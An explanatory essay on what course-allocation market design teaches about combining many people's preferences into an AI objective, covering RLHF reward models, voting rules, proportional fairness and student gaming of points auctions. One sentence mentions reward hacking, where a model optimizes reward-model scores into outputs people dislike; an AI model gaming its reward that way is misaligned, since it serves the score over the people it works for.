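# What course allocation teaches about building an AI objective from many people's preferences

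## Two problems of combining preferences

Course allocation is the task of dividing a limited number of places in university courses among students who want different things. Economists study it as part of market design, which develops rules for sharing out scarce goods, and several universities have replaced one rule with another and measured the difference. Developers of AI systems face a related task when they train a model on the judgements of many people who disagree. They too have to ask people what they want, turn the answers into a result and check whether the result is good. Because this is an analogy, a lesson from course allocation applies to AI only where the two tasks share whatever produced it, so this section describes both.

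### Seats in courses

More than 6,500 undergraduate institutions in the United States assign schedules to nearly twenty million students every term, according to *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (Kornbluth and Kushnir, 2024). *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes what makes this hard at the Wharton School, a business school with about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a term. Each student wants several courses, and their tastes differ. Some courses meet at the same hour, and every course has a limited number of seats. Students also may not pay for a place with real money. *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2008) cites cases in which administrators punished students who sold seats for cash.

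Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, each need two more courses. Four courses have one seat left each: Negotiation, Venture Capital, Statistics and Tax Law. Venture Capital and Tax Law clash, so no one can take both. Ana prefers the courses in the order listed. Ben's order is the same, except that he puts Venture Capital ahead of Negotiation.

Those two lists are ordinal preferences, which rank the courses without showing how strongly each student feels about them. Cardinal preferences include that strength. Suppose each student would give 100 points to a favourite course, 60 to a second choice, 20 to Statistics and 10 to Tax Law. Dropping from second choice to third would then hurt four times as much as dropping from third to fourth, which can't be seen from the lists alone.

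A mechanism is a fixed rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome, in this case two students' lists into two schedules. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no one can do better without someone else doing worse. Giving Ana Venture Capital and Statistics, and Ben Negotiation and Tax Law, would not be Pareto efficient, because both students would prefer to trade schedules. After the trade, Ana has 110 points' worth of courses and Ben has 120. The new outcome is also envy-free, meaning that neither student prefers the other's schedule to their own. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. If a lottery decides whether Ana or Ben chooses first, Ana's list cannot change her place in the order, and she does best by listing the courses she really wants.

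Adding up points course by course simplifies students' preferences, sometimes badly. Bichler, Merting and Uzunoglu (2018), in *Assigning Course Schedules*, studied informatics students at the Technical University of Munich who needed one tutorial group in each of three or four classes. These students cared most about having their tutorials close together, on few days, with time for lunch. A student might like each of three groups individually, but the combination can require three separate trips across the city. Students therefore have preferences over bundles of groups, and in one term a Munich computer science student could choose among more than 700,000 bundles.

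### Judgements of AI outputs

A large language model trained only to predict text may give repetitive or harmful answers, so developers then tune it on people's judgements, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic procedure.

Developers begin by collecting comparisons. They show a person a prompt and two outputs, and ask which output better meets some criterion, such as being helpful. Some developers ask the person to rank or score several outputs at once.

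Next they fit a reward model, typically a neural network that gives every output a number. The usual way to connect numbers with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that a person picks output A over output B depend on the gap between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, the predicted split is even. If A's reward is higher by 1, A is predicted to win about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Developers adjust the network until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. This procedure assumes that a single true reward lies behind everyone's answers and treats departures from it as noise. When people actually disagree, it therefore merges their preferences by a statistical rule that Conitzer and colleagues call "rather intransparent or flawed".

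The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, because the scores are only estimates and optimizing for them hard enough can produce outputs that score well but that people dislike. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this failure under the headings of reward hacking and overoptimization.

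Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a family of direct methods that skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. These methods still turn the people's answers into one tuned model.

The other common approach starts from written principles. In constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model revises its own answers using principles from the list. A feedback model then reads some of the principles alongside two answers and indicates which answer fits them better, and these judgements train the reward model. This reduces the number of human comparisons, but Conitzer and colleagues point out that someone must still decide who has a say in the list and how to combine conflicting proposals for it. The Anthropic researchers said they had picked their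 principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

Either route produces an AI objective, which is whatever developers train or instruct a system to pursue. Its stakeholders are the people or groups whose preferences are meant to count in it. They can be different from the people who answer the questions. Ana fills in her own form, but many AI developers have recruited judges through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

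### Eliciting, aggregating, auditing

Eliciting preferences means getting them from people in a usable form. In *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms*, Bissias, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to rate courses from 1 to 7, with an 8 for anything their degree required. To spare students effort, they didn't ask about bundles of courses, and they filtered the list of 96 course sections by each student's level and interests. The average senior still faced 82. Every format involves a similar trade-off between detail and effort. Conitzer and colleagues want feedback that is natural to give, informative about what people value and usable in training, and they note that a format can easily fail one of these requirements. For example, people could easily sort a model's answers alphabetically, but a developer would learn nothing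 about their values from the result.

Aggregating means turning the reports into an outcome, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the reports. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules each rank a different option first using the same ballots.

Auditing means checking the reports and the outcome against independent evidence. This is often the hardest part to arrange, because the mechanism records only what people choose to report. In *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, a study of Harvard Business School, Budish and Cantillon (2010) unusually had both the lists that students submitted to get courses and their answers to a survey by the school's administration about the same courses. They argue that the survey answers were honest. By comparing the two, they could see which students had misreported their preferences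 and how much harm this did.

When an audit finds a gap between reported and real preferences, the auditors have to work out what kind of gap it is. One kind is a strategic misreport, a false report made to get a better outcome. Quest University, a small college in Canada, cancelled courses that drew fewer than about five students, but only after registration, when the good alternatives had filled up. *The Quest Draft* (Hoshino and Raible-Clark, 2014) describes how students who wanted an unpopular course would register for a popular one in the same month, wait to hear that their real choice would run, and then switch. Some of the unpopular courses were cancelled as a result. A clearer form would not have helped, because these students already understood the form. The remedy was to change the rule so that the university decided on cancellations before it set anyone's schedule.

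A reporting error is a report that differs from the real preference by mistake, or because the format cannot express it. Changing incentives does little to fix such errors. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, estimate that a Wharton student might face hundreds of millions of possible schedules, too many for even an honest student to rank by hand. Better tools might help. In Munich, students entered their free hours, preferred days and the breaks they needed. Software then ranked the bundles and showed students the top 30 to correct.

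It can be difficult to tell whether people are misreporting their preferences strategically or are just overwhelmed by the task. After the Munich allocation, 28% of the students who answered a survey agreed that they had strategically hidden some of their least preferred time slots. Bichler and colleagues suspect that many were simply trimming an unmanageable list, but the survey can't settle this with 169 replies from 1,736 students. AI training data has the same ambiguity. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, lists tired annotators and strategic annotators among the reasons why a recorded comparison may not match a real preference. Shorter sessions could help tired annotators but wouldn't change the incentives of those who misreport deliberately.

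### The two simplest rules

According to Bichler and colleagues, first-come-first-served registration is the most widely used rule. Registration opens at a set time, and each student takes whatever is still free. At Quest, which capped every class at 20, registration for each year group opened at 4:30 in the afternoon, and the most popular courses were often full by 4:31. Students could see that getting a place depended on reflexes and on knowing where on campus the Wi-Fi was fastest. The university dropped the system in 2013.

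Of the Munich students who answered the survey, 37% preferred first-come-first-served to the lottery-based mechanism that had replaced it. Some thought it fair that students who made the effort to log in early should do better, and others disliked the work of ranking bundles. The old rule was also not obviously worse on average. When Bichler and colleagues simulated it on the preferences of 1,415 students, the schedules students received had an average rank of 2.21 on their own lists, compared with 2.20 under the new mechanism. But 381 students in the simulation envied a classmate under first-come-first-served, meaning that their chances were plainly worse, by their own ranking, than the classmate's, while no student did under the new mechanism. First-come-first-served is also harder to audit, because it records only the best schedule left when each student logged in, and a registrar can't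 learn from that what the student would have liked.

Random serial dictatorship removes the race. A lottery puts the students in order, and each in turn takes an entire schedule from the seats that remain. Variants are common. Kornbluth and Kushnir name Princeton, Duke and Columbia among the universities where students choose by seniority, with random tie-breaks and some reserved seats. The rule is strategy-proof, for the reason shown in Ana's example. It is also Pareto efficient once the lottery is over, because any seat a later student would rather have is held by someone who preferred it to what was left.

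The problem is that the results are lopsided. If Ana goes first, she takes Negotiation and Venture Capital, worth 160 points to her, and Ben gets Statistics and Tax Law, worth 30 to him. If Ben goes first, he gets 160 points and she gets 30. Before the draw, each can expect an average of 95 points, less than the 110 and 120 they would get if each had their favourite course and one of the dull ones. Once the draw has taken place, though, no trade can help the loser without hurting the winner.

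Budish and Cantillon call the cause "callousness". A lucky student takes a second or a tenth choice without regard to whether it is an unlucky student's first, and the winners gain less than the losers lose. They estimated the damage using data from Harvard, where about 900 students shared roughly 9,000 seats through a draft, in which students take turns receiving one course each. Although students gamed the draft heavily, 60% of them got their favourite course, compared with 47% in a simulation of random serial dictatorship. The average rank of the ten courses in a schedule was 8.35 under the draft and 8.94 under the dictatorship, where 5.5 would mean that everyone got their top ten. The comparison depends on assumptions about how students value whole schedules, because the data covered only single courses, but the draft did better under both assumptions that Budish and Cantillon tried.

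Several economists have proved, under slightly different conditions, that when people want bundles and cannot pay, dictatorships are essentially the only mechanisms that are both strategy-proof and Pareto efficient. A registrar who wants a fairer, less callous mechanism therefore has to give up part of one property or the other. Course Match, which Wharton adopted in 2013, satisfies approximate versions of both.

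## Separate shares and one shared objective

Course Match gives each student a separate schedule, as did the drafts and lotteries before it. Ana's seat in Negotiation belongs only to her, and Ben may be happier with other courses. Standard RLHF instead produces one model that all its users have to share, even if they want different things. This difference is the main objection to applying lessons from course allocation to AI.

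If every student wants the same course, the seats run out, but if every stakeholder wants the same behaviour from a model, the developer can provide it. Conflict over a model's behaviour comes from disagreement rather than scarcity, so a rule that handles scarcity well may do nothing to resolve it.

This objection is strongest when developers train one shared model for everyone. It is weaker when a model adapts to each user or group, because people then no longer get the same thing. It is also weaker when an organization needs to divide something scarce, such as computing time on an expensive model, which is much closer to handing out course seats.

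### Fairness without separate shares

Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, illustrate the problem with a couple going out to dinner. Alice likes Italian food and dislikes Indian food, and Bob has the opposite tastes. They eat the same food wherever they go, so Alice would gain nothing by swapping places with Bob. Any shared outcome is therefore envy-free, even if a single stakeholder dictates the whole AI objective, because everyone receives the same model. Other people might well resent the dictator's power, but envy-freeness only compares what people receive. Pareto efficiency doesn't rule out a dictator either, since any change the dictator dislikes leaves someone worse off.

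Conitzer, Freeman and Shah turn to proportionality instead. With n people, each should get at least 1/n of the satisfaction they would get from making every decision alone. A single dinner can't do this for both Alice and Bob, but dinner and a film might if Alice picks the restaurant and Bob picks the film. Without lotteries, proportionality needs several decisions, so that people can give up some to get others. Writing a list of principles for an AI system involves several decisions.

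When there are many people, however, individual proportionality guarantees each person very little. Suppose 100 stakeholders have to settle ten yes-or-no questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether it makes jokes or volunteers medical advice. Each person's proportional share is a tenth of one decision. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah also define a looser standard, similar to envy bounded by one good, which is met if changing one decision would bring a person up to their share. It is met even for someone who lost all ten decisions. They say that their standards are most interesting when there are at least as many decisions as people, but an AI system may have millions of stakeholders, so useful protection has to come from standards for groups.

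### Ten decisions and two groups

Suppose that 60 of the 100 stakeholders agree on all ten questions and the other 40 want the opposite every time. A majority vote on each question gives the larger group all ten decisions, and would do the same if it had only 51 members. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) proposes that if α% of the voters always agree, they should approve of at least α% of the decisions. Here that means six decisions for the larger group and four for the smaller one. A group that agrees less often is guaranteed fewer decisions. If the 40 people agreed with one another on only five questions, they would be entitled to two. The guarantee covers any set of people who agree, so nobody has to sort stakeholders by religion or nationality beforehand.

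*A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2023) explains the reasoning behind such claims. Even if giving a group some decisions might block what other people want, the group still deserves them if its claim, relative to its size, is stronger than theirs.

Proportional Approval Voting is one rule that meets the standard. It gives each person one point for the first decision they approve of, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third and so on, and picks the set of decisions with the highest total. Here the rule gives the larger group six decisions and the smaller group four, because a seventh for the larger group would add 60 × 1/7, or about 8.6 points, but take 40 × 1/4, or 10 points, from the smaller group.

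*Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) reviews two ideas from economics that lead to the same split of six and four. One is to maximize Nash welfare, the product of everyone's satisfaction. Under majority rule, the product is zero because 40 people get nothing. Moving from six and four to seven and three would multiply the product by (7/6)^60 × (3/4)^40, or about a tenth.

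The other idea, the core, checks an outcome against what each group could claim for itself. Suppose a group could choose any outcome, but its members' satisfaction was multiplied by the group's share of the population. The group has a valid complaint if some choice would still leave at least one member better off than the actual outcome does, and none worse off. The 40 people could claim all ten decisions, which are worth four to them after multiplying by 0.4. Under majority rule they get none, so they have a valid complaint. With a split of six and four, both they and the other 60 already get what they could claim.

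This fairness lowers total satisfaction if every decision matters equally to everyone. Majority rule produces 600 units (60 people each get their way on ten decisions), and the proportional split produces 520. But people rarely care equally about everything. Suppose each member of the larger group gives 14 points to each of six questions and 4 points to each of the other four, while each member of the smaller group gives 2 points to each of the six and 22 to each of the four. Majority rule is then worth 6,000 points in total. If each group instead decides the questions it cares about most, the total is 8,560. Majority rule here has the same "callousness" that Budish and Cantillon found in random serial dictatorship. A developer who knows only which side people are on can't tell which questions each group should decide.

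Chandak and colleagues also tried proportional rules on answers to the Moral Machine, a survey about ethical dilemmas facing self-driving cars. They trained a separate preference model for each country, used those models to vote on new dilemmas and compared the results with the choices of one model trained on answers from every country. Unless the voters had similar preferences, the proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly. Each voter was a model of a whole country, though, so the test couldn't measure how fair the results were to people who disagreed with their compatriots.

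Simply averaging people's preferences can give a minority too little say. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses a car that follows the average of two groups' preferences, and finds that the smaller group gets its way less often than its share of the population would suggest, even if everyone is honest. A majority can also cancel the minority's influence by misreporting its own preferences. For example, if 60 people want a setting of 6 and the other 40 report 0, the 60 can report 10 to make the average exactly 6.

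### The limits of proportionality

The six-and-four split assumes that the ten questions are independent. Real ones may not be. For example, a model can't give everyone full medical advice and also always refuse to give any. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) deals with accept-or-reject questions that constrain one another. Masařík and colleagues prove that Proportional Approval Voting and another leading rule keep their strong guarantees only if making room for one option never requires dropping more than one other. Complete rankings don't meet this condition, because putting A above B and B above C forces A above C. In RLHF, a reward model in effect ranks outputs, so it is harder to give a minority a proportional share of the result than it would be with a list of separate principles.

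Harmful behaviours are a more serious limit. Cookson and colleagues show that the usual definition of the core stops making sense when a shared decision, such as where to put a landfill, imposes burdens, because a group that chooses its own outcome also burdens outsiders. A similar problem arises if 10% of stakeholders want a model to help them harass people. Those stakeholders have no good claim to 10% of the model's behaviour, and a developer would have to exclude harmful behaviours before applying a proportional rule.

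Course allocation is nevertheless mathematically linked to shared decisions. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah point out that dividing goods is a special case of making shared decisions, in which everyone jointly decides who gets each item and each person cares only about which items they get themselves. Some guarantees weaken without that last condition. Suppose five people face ten issues, and we want each person to get at least as much satisfaction as they would from deciding their two least important issues. If the issues are who gets which item, maximizing Nash welfare always achieves this. For shared decisions in general, it guarantees only a fifth of that amount.

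The pricing idea behind Course Match can also be used to choose one outcome for everyone. In a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, people have equal budgets of artificial money and face the same prices, but can buy different things. A Lindahl equilibrium keeps the equal budgets but sets different prices for different people, so that they all choose the same thing. Suppose a lottery will decide between A and B, 60 people want A, 40 want B, and each has a budget of 1/100. A certainty of A costs its supporters 1/60, a certainty of B costs its supporters 1/40, and smaller chances cost proportionally less. Each supporter of A can then afford a 60% chance of A, and each supporter of B a 40% chance of B, so everyone chooses the same lottery.

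Cookson and colleagues explain that the Lindahl equilibrium generalizes the equal-income equilibrium when goods are divisible and satisfaction adds up across them. Course seats aren't divisible, and students' preferences over schedules often don't add up, so this result doesn't turn Course Match into a method for choosing AI objectives. Setting personal prices would also require knowing what each person values, and people would have a reason to hide that.

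### How RLHF combines preferences by default

Developers use a voting rule when they train a reward model, though most don't choose it deliberately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of learned auctions, voting systems and AI alignment, describes the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) as an implicit rule for combining preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) had already shown that RLHF ranks outputs by Borda count when developers fit a single Bradley–Terry model to many people's pooled comparisons. With three outputs, Borda count gives two points for each person's favourite, one for their second choice and none for their last.

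Suppose 60 people rank the outputs A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Output | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B. The reward model reproduces this result because, at the best fit, the number of wins it predicts for each output equals the number in the data. If people compare every pair equally often, the output with the most wins must get the highest reward, and B has the most because everyone prefers it to C. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. With these rewards, the model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but B wins only 40% of those comparisons in the data.

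B may still be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last. C's effect on the result should worry a developer more. Nobody prefers C to B, but without C in the comparisons, A would win by 60 to 40. A developer's choice of outputs to compare can therefore decide the result. Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If 21 of A's supporters falsely rank B last, B drops to 119 points and A wins. Other researchers have looked for versions of RLHF in which people do best by reporting honestly.

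Siththaranjan and colleagues worry about people who are outvoted in this process. In their example, a company trains a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts poorer students. They call income "hidden context", meaning information that affects people's answers but isn't available to the reward model.

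They also developed a way to detect hidden context by training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each output, with a probability for each, instead of one number. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. In one version of the method, the outputs themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness data, 77% when it learned only from the harmlessness data, and 53% when it learned from both. The drop was a sign that the raters were applying different standards. Registrars have no direct equivalent of this check, but developers can use it as an audit to find out whether a single score is hiding a disagreement.

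The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any output any score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied a more restricted model, which scores each output by a weighted sum of its features. They found that standard training can then break two basic rules. The model may rank one output above another even though everyone prefers the other. It may also fail to reproduce a ranking in which the order of every pair has majority support, even when the model can express that ranking. They designed an alternative that avoids both failures. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a more practical algorithm, which produces fewer violations than Bradley–Terry on synthetic and real preferences but doesn't always eliminate them. Much of this research treats outputs as an unstructured list, according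 to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), which instead studies preferences based on distance.

### What comparisons leave out

Because comparisons are ordinal, they give little information about how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much damage this can do. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction a developer could achieve by knowing everyone's true values to the average a training method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people may get, on average, only half the satisfaction they could have had.

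Their model gives every output a value between 0 and 1 for each person. A number β controls how closely choices follow those values. At β = 5, someone choosing between outputs worth 1 and 0 picks the better one about 99% of the time, and someone choosing between outputs worth 0.6 and 0.4 does so about 73% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

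(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. Collecting more people's comparisons doesn't help. A few people who care intensely about an output can't do more than choose it nearly every time. Many people who slightly prefer something else will choose it a little more than half the time. In the right proportions these effects cancel out, and the data look like coin flips even though one output would make people much happier on average.

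Standard RLHF does worse than this limit. Its distortion can be about twice as high for large values of β, and it can grow exponentially with β when developers also keep the model close to its original version, as they usually do. The distortion also depends on which pairs people compare, and for some ways of choosing pairs it can be arbitrarily high. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat in comparisons averaged over everyone, does reach the best possible guarantee.

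In the example with 60 and 40 people, Nash learning would choose A, which beats both B and C by 60 to 40, while RLHF chooses B. Either choice could be a mistake. Suppose people always choose what they value more. If the 60 people value A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the other 40 value A at 0 and B at 1, then B averages 0.94 and A averages 0.6. If the 60 instead value B at 0.1 and the 40 value A at 0.8, A averages 0.92 and B averages 0.46. The comparisons are identical in both situations, so developers can't fix the problem with a better rule for combining them and would have to ask people something else.

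### Lessons for one shared model

Course allocation has most to offer a shared model in how it collects preferences. AI developers could collect ratings, as Amherst does from its students, or give people a limited number of points to spread over a list of principles. They could also ask each person several questions and record which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues note that a sufficiently elaborate rule might use patterns in each person's answers to find people with intense preferences, although they prove that this doesn't fix RLHF or Nash learning. People can also exaggerate their scores, and may find scores harder to give than comparisons.

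Rules for aggregating preferences carry over less well. A seat limit or a common price has no obvious meaning for a behaviour that everyone experiences. Pareto efficiency and Nash welfare do carry over, though Nash welfare has the weaker guarantees that Conitzer, Freeman and Shah found.

Auditors can check the preferences people report against a separate survey, as Budish and Cantillon did at Harvard. A registrar can also look up where each student's schedule stands on that student's own list, but stakeholders all share one AI objective. An auditor could instead estimate how satisfied each group is with the shared model and how satisfied it would be with the best model for that group alone. The auditor should also see which outputs people compared and how often, because this can change the result substantially. Finally, the auditor can check whether the reward model reverses any ranking that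 everyone agreed on, which would be a mistake.

### Models that adapt

Part of the objection disappears if the model can treat people differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two equally common types of user. Each type values its favourite answer at 1 and the other at 0, and the two types have different favourites. Giving everyone the same answer, or the same random mix of answers, yields an average value of 0.5. A model that recognizes each user's type can give everyone their favourite, which raises the average to 1.

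Someone can be both a young parent and a coffee expert but still needs one answer, so developers can't just train a separate model for each group. Brodkey and colleagues designed a method that combines the policies it has learned for all of a user's groups. It needs only one comparison per person and gives every group a guarantee as good as the one Nash learning gives the whole population. They tested it on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six overlapping groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, which trains one policy for everybody. Serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning left the worst-served group worse off than no training at all. It is hard to say how large the gain would be for a chatbot,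 because the test used only four coffees and the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at some of the data.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require choosing groups in advance. It trains a small set of weighted reward models so that, for any two outputs, the total weight of the models preferring one matches the share of people who prefer it. In the example above, a model with a weight of 60% that ranks A, B, C and a model with a weight of 40% that ranks B, C, A would match the data perfectly. In larger problems, many different sets can fit the same data, so the models don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. In the paper's experiments, the trained sets matched people's disagreements better than the best possible single reward model.

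The developer still has to decide how to use the set. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers or a combined one, picking the model that best fits a user's stated preferences, or choosing a model at random according to the weights. These choices raise the aggregation problem again. A random choice gives the 40% their preferred answer about 40% of the time, while a single combined answer requires a compromise. Halpern and colleagues keep the set small, partly because they fear that tailoring a model to each individual would create echo chambers.

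Envy also becomes meaningful again when users get different behaviour. An auditor could show people answers from their own version and from other groups' versions, and ask which they prefer. If many prefer another group's version, the developer has probably classified them wrongly. The developer can usually give them the version they want, whereas a registrar can't copy a seat in Negotiation. Course allocation's lessons about eliciting preferences therefore matter more here than its rules for rationing seats. However, behaviour that affects third parties remains a shared decision. For example, a user who wants a model that helps with harassment shouldn't get one just because everyone else can have a different version.

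### Dividing computing time

Computing time resembles course seats much more closely. Suppose a university owns a cluster of AI chips that several research teams want to use. When one team uses an hour, no other team can have it, and each team cares mainly about its own hours. The concepts of envy, equal budgets and prices all apply here, and the university can compare each team's share with what it asked for. Hours are also easier to split than course seats. Bundles can still cause trouble, as they did in Munich, because a team may need 100 chips at once and have no use for 50.

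The same would apply to a limited number of queries to an expensive model, or to the time of experts who check its answers. Dividing such resources is the closest match to course allocation, but it contributes least to choosing an AI objective, because a fair division doesn't settle what the model should do.

### Whether preferences are the right input

Some researchers think it is a mistake to build an AI objective from preferences at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people form preferences from deeper values and reasons, often on the spot, and change them with the context. What someone would enjoy can also differ from what they think is right. Most users might say they would like a model that writes copyrighted stories, even if many would agree on reflection that authors should have a veto. If most raters don't notice a certain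 kind of discrimination, giving every rater equal weight will build their blind spot into the model.

They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. They add that RLHF already partly works this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than report what they personally want.

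The criticism is stronger for AI than for course allocation. Ana is usually the best judge of which courses she wants, and her choice mostly affects her. Even so, universities limit her choice by setting degree requirements first and allocating seats within them. Someone who rates an AI's answers is judging what other people will read, sometimes on subjects the rater knows little about. That is a good reason to set some limits that a vote can't change, and perhaps to give more weight to people whom a decision could harm.

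It is still worth asking people what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves describe elicited preferences as information about what we really care about, and negotiating standards requires information too. As with the principles in constitutional AI, someone still has to decide who takes part and how to settle disagreements. Conitzer and colleagues, in their work on social choice for AI, suggest that people could give feedback on whole conversations or published principles as well as on single answers. A badly worded question can distort judgements about principles as well as preferences about courses, and people can misreport either strategically.

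The reply works less well for aggregation. Negotiators can persuade one another or settle on a standard that nobody would have listed first. No formula that takes their original views as fixed will produce that standard. A vote or a proportional rule is more useful for the disagreements that remain after they talk.

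## How students game points auctions and drafts

Business schools have used points auctions to allocate courses for decades. Every student gets the same number of points to bid on courses, and the highest bidders get the seats. An AI developer could similarly give people points to spread across a list of principles. Columbia, Berkeley, Northwestern, Yale and Michigan have all used versions of the auction, as did Wharton until 2013. Harvard Business School used a draft instead. Under both systems, students could often do better by misreporting what they wanted, and researchers at Michigan and Harvard measured how many did so and how much harm this did.

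### Bids with two jobs

*Course Bidding at Business Schools* (Sönmez and Ünver, 2010) describes a rule close to the one at Michigan. The registrar puts all students' bids for all courses into one list and works down from the highest. A bid succeeds if the course still has a seat and the student still has room in her schedule. The price of a full course is its lowest successful bid, and the price of a course with empty seats is zero.

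Suppose Chloe has 1,000 points to bid on two courses that meet at the same hour, Bankruptcy and Private Equity, and she prefers Bankruptcy. Based on past auctions, she expects to need 100 points for Bankruptcy and 700 for Private Equity. She bids 150 on Bankruptcy to leave a margin, and the other 850 on Private Equity in case 150 isn't enough. Her estimates are right, so both bids are high enough. But the registrar processes the highest bids first, so it gives her Private Equity and then rejects her bid for Bankruptcy because the two courses conflict.

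The registrar used Chloe's bids both to rank her claim to each seat against other students' claims and to infer which course she liked better. She bid more on Private Equity only because a seat in it took more points to win, so the inference was a mistake. The schools' instructions contained the same conflict. The law school at the University of Colorado told students that by bidding "you express the strength of your preferences". Columbia and Berkeley advised students that for a course unlikely to fill, "you may bid a token point or two". A student who takes that advice will bid almost nothing on a favourite course that nobody else wants.

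Chloe could protect herself by bidding more on Bankruptcy than on Private Equity, but she would then lose Private Equity as a backup. Getting it takes a bid above 700, and her 1,000 points aren't enough to bid that much and even more on Bankruptcy. Sönmez and Ünver work through a similar choice, in which a student has 1,001 points and needs only one of two courses, worth 200 and 175 to her. Under the Michigan rule, her best bids are 501 and 500. If the registrar knew which course she preferred, she would do better to bid 300 and 701, which slightly lowers her chance of getting the first course and greatly raises her chance of getting the second. With the probabilities in their example, her expected value rises from 181 to about 187.

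In another of their examples, a student can miss her favourite course even with the best possible bid. She needs five courses and likes six. Her favourite is worth 150 to her and never fills up. The other five are worth 100 each, and a bid on any of them has a 70% chance of succeeding at 200 points or 80% at 250. Her best plan is to bid one point on the favourite and 200 on each of the others. If at least one of the large bids fails, she gets the favourite. But there is a 17% chance (0.7^5) that all five succeed and fill her schedule before the registrar reaches her one-point bid. She then misses her favourite course while it still has empty seats, and takes a seat in a popular course that somebody else may have wanted more.

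Sönmez and Ünver propose asking students to rank courses as well as bid on them. Each student first applies for her top choices, as many as fit in a schedule. Each course provisionally keeps its highest bidders and rejects the rest, who then apply for their next choices. A later applicant with a higher bid can displace someone a course was keeping. When no course rejects anyone, the places become final. Chloe would apply for Bankruptcy and get in with her 150 points, and her bid on Private Equity would never be used.

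This is a version of the deferred acceptance algorithm that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Students do best by ranking courses honestly, provided that no one student can noticeably move the prices and that how much a student likes one course doesn't depend on the others she gets. Her ranking only determines which courses she takes from those her bids can win. When bidding, she still has to guess what other students will do, and some students may still want to trade courses afterward.

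### Points with no later use

People who lose in an auction with real money keep their money, a safeguard that a points auction lacks. Budish gives the example of Alice, who has 1,000 points and bids honestly on four courses. She bids 700 on course A, 200 on B and 50 each on C and D. The prices are 900, 250, 100 and 75, so all her bids fail, even though her 1,000 points would have been exactly enough to buy A and C.

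If these were dollars, the result would make sense. Alice wouldn't want to pay $900 for something worth $700 to her, and she could spend the money elsewhere. A buyer with real money wants the bundle with the largest gap between value and price,

value of the courses − their total price

whereas a student whose points expire should want the bundle with the greatest

value of the courses, as long as their total price is within her budget.

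Budish criticizes schools for running their auctions as if the first formula described students, when the second one did. Alice has no use for 1,000 leftover points. She will regret her honest bids, and next time she will probably put nearly everything on course A.

Some schools let students keep points for more than one term. At Northwestern's Kellogg School, second-year students had one budget for three quarters. But any points left after a student's final term are still worthless.

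The economist Canice Prendergast helped design a market in which American food banks use an artificial currency to bid on loads of donated food. Unlike students, who eventually graduate and have no more use for their points, food banks can keep saving what they don't spend. A food bank that is outbid for today's cereal, or finds the price too high, can use the same currency for next week's vegetables. Spending the currency on one load means giving up other food, much as it would with money, so a high bid is better evidence that the bidder values the load.

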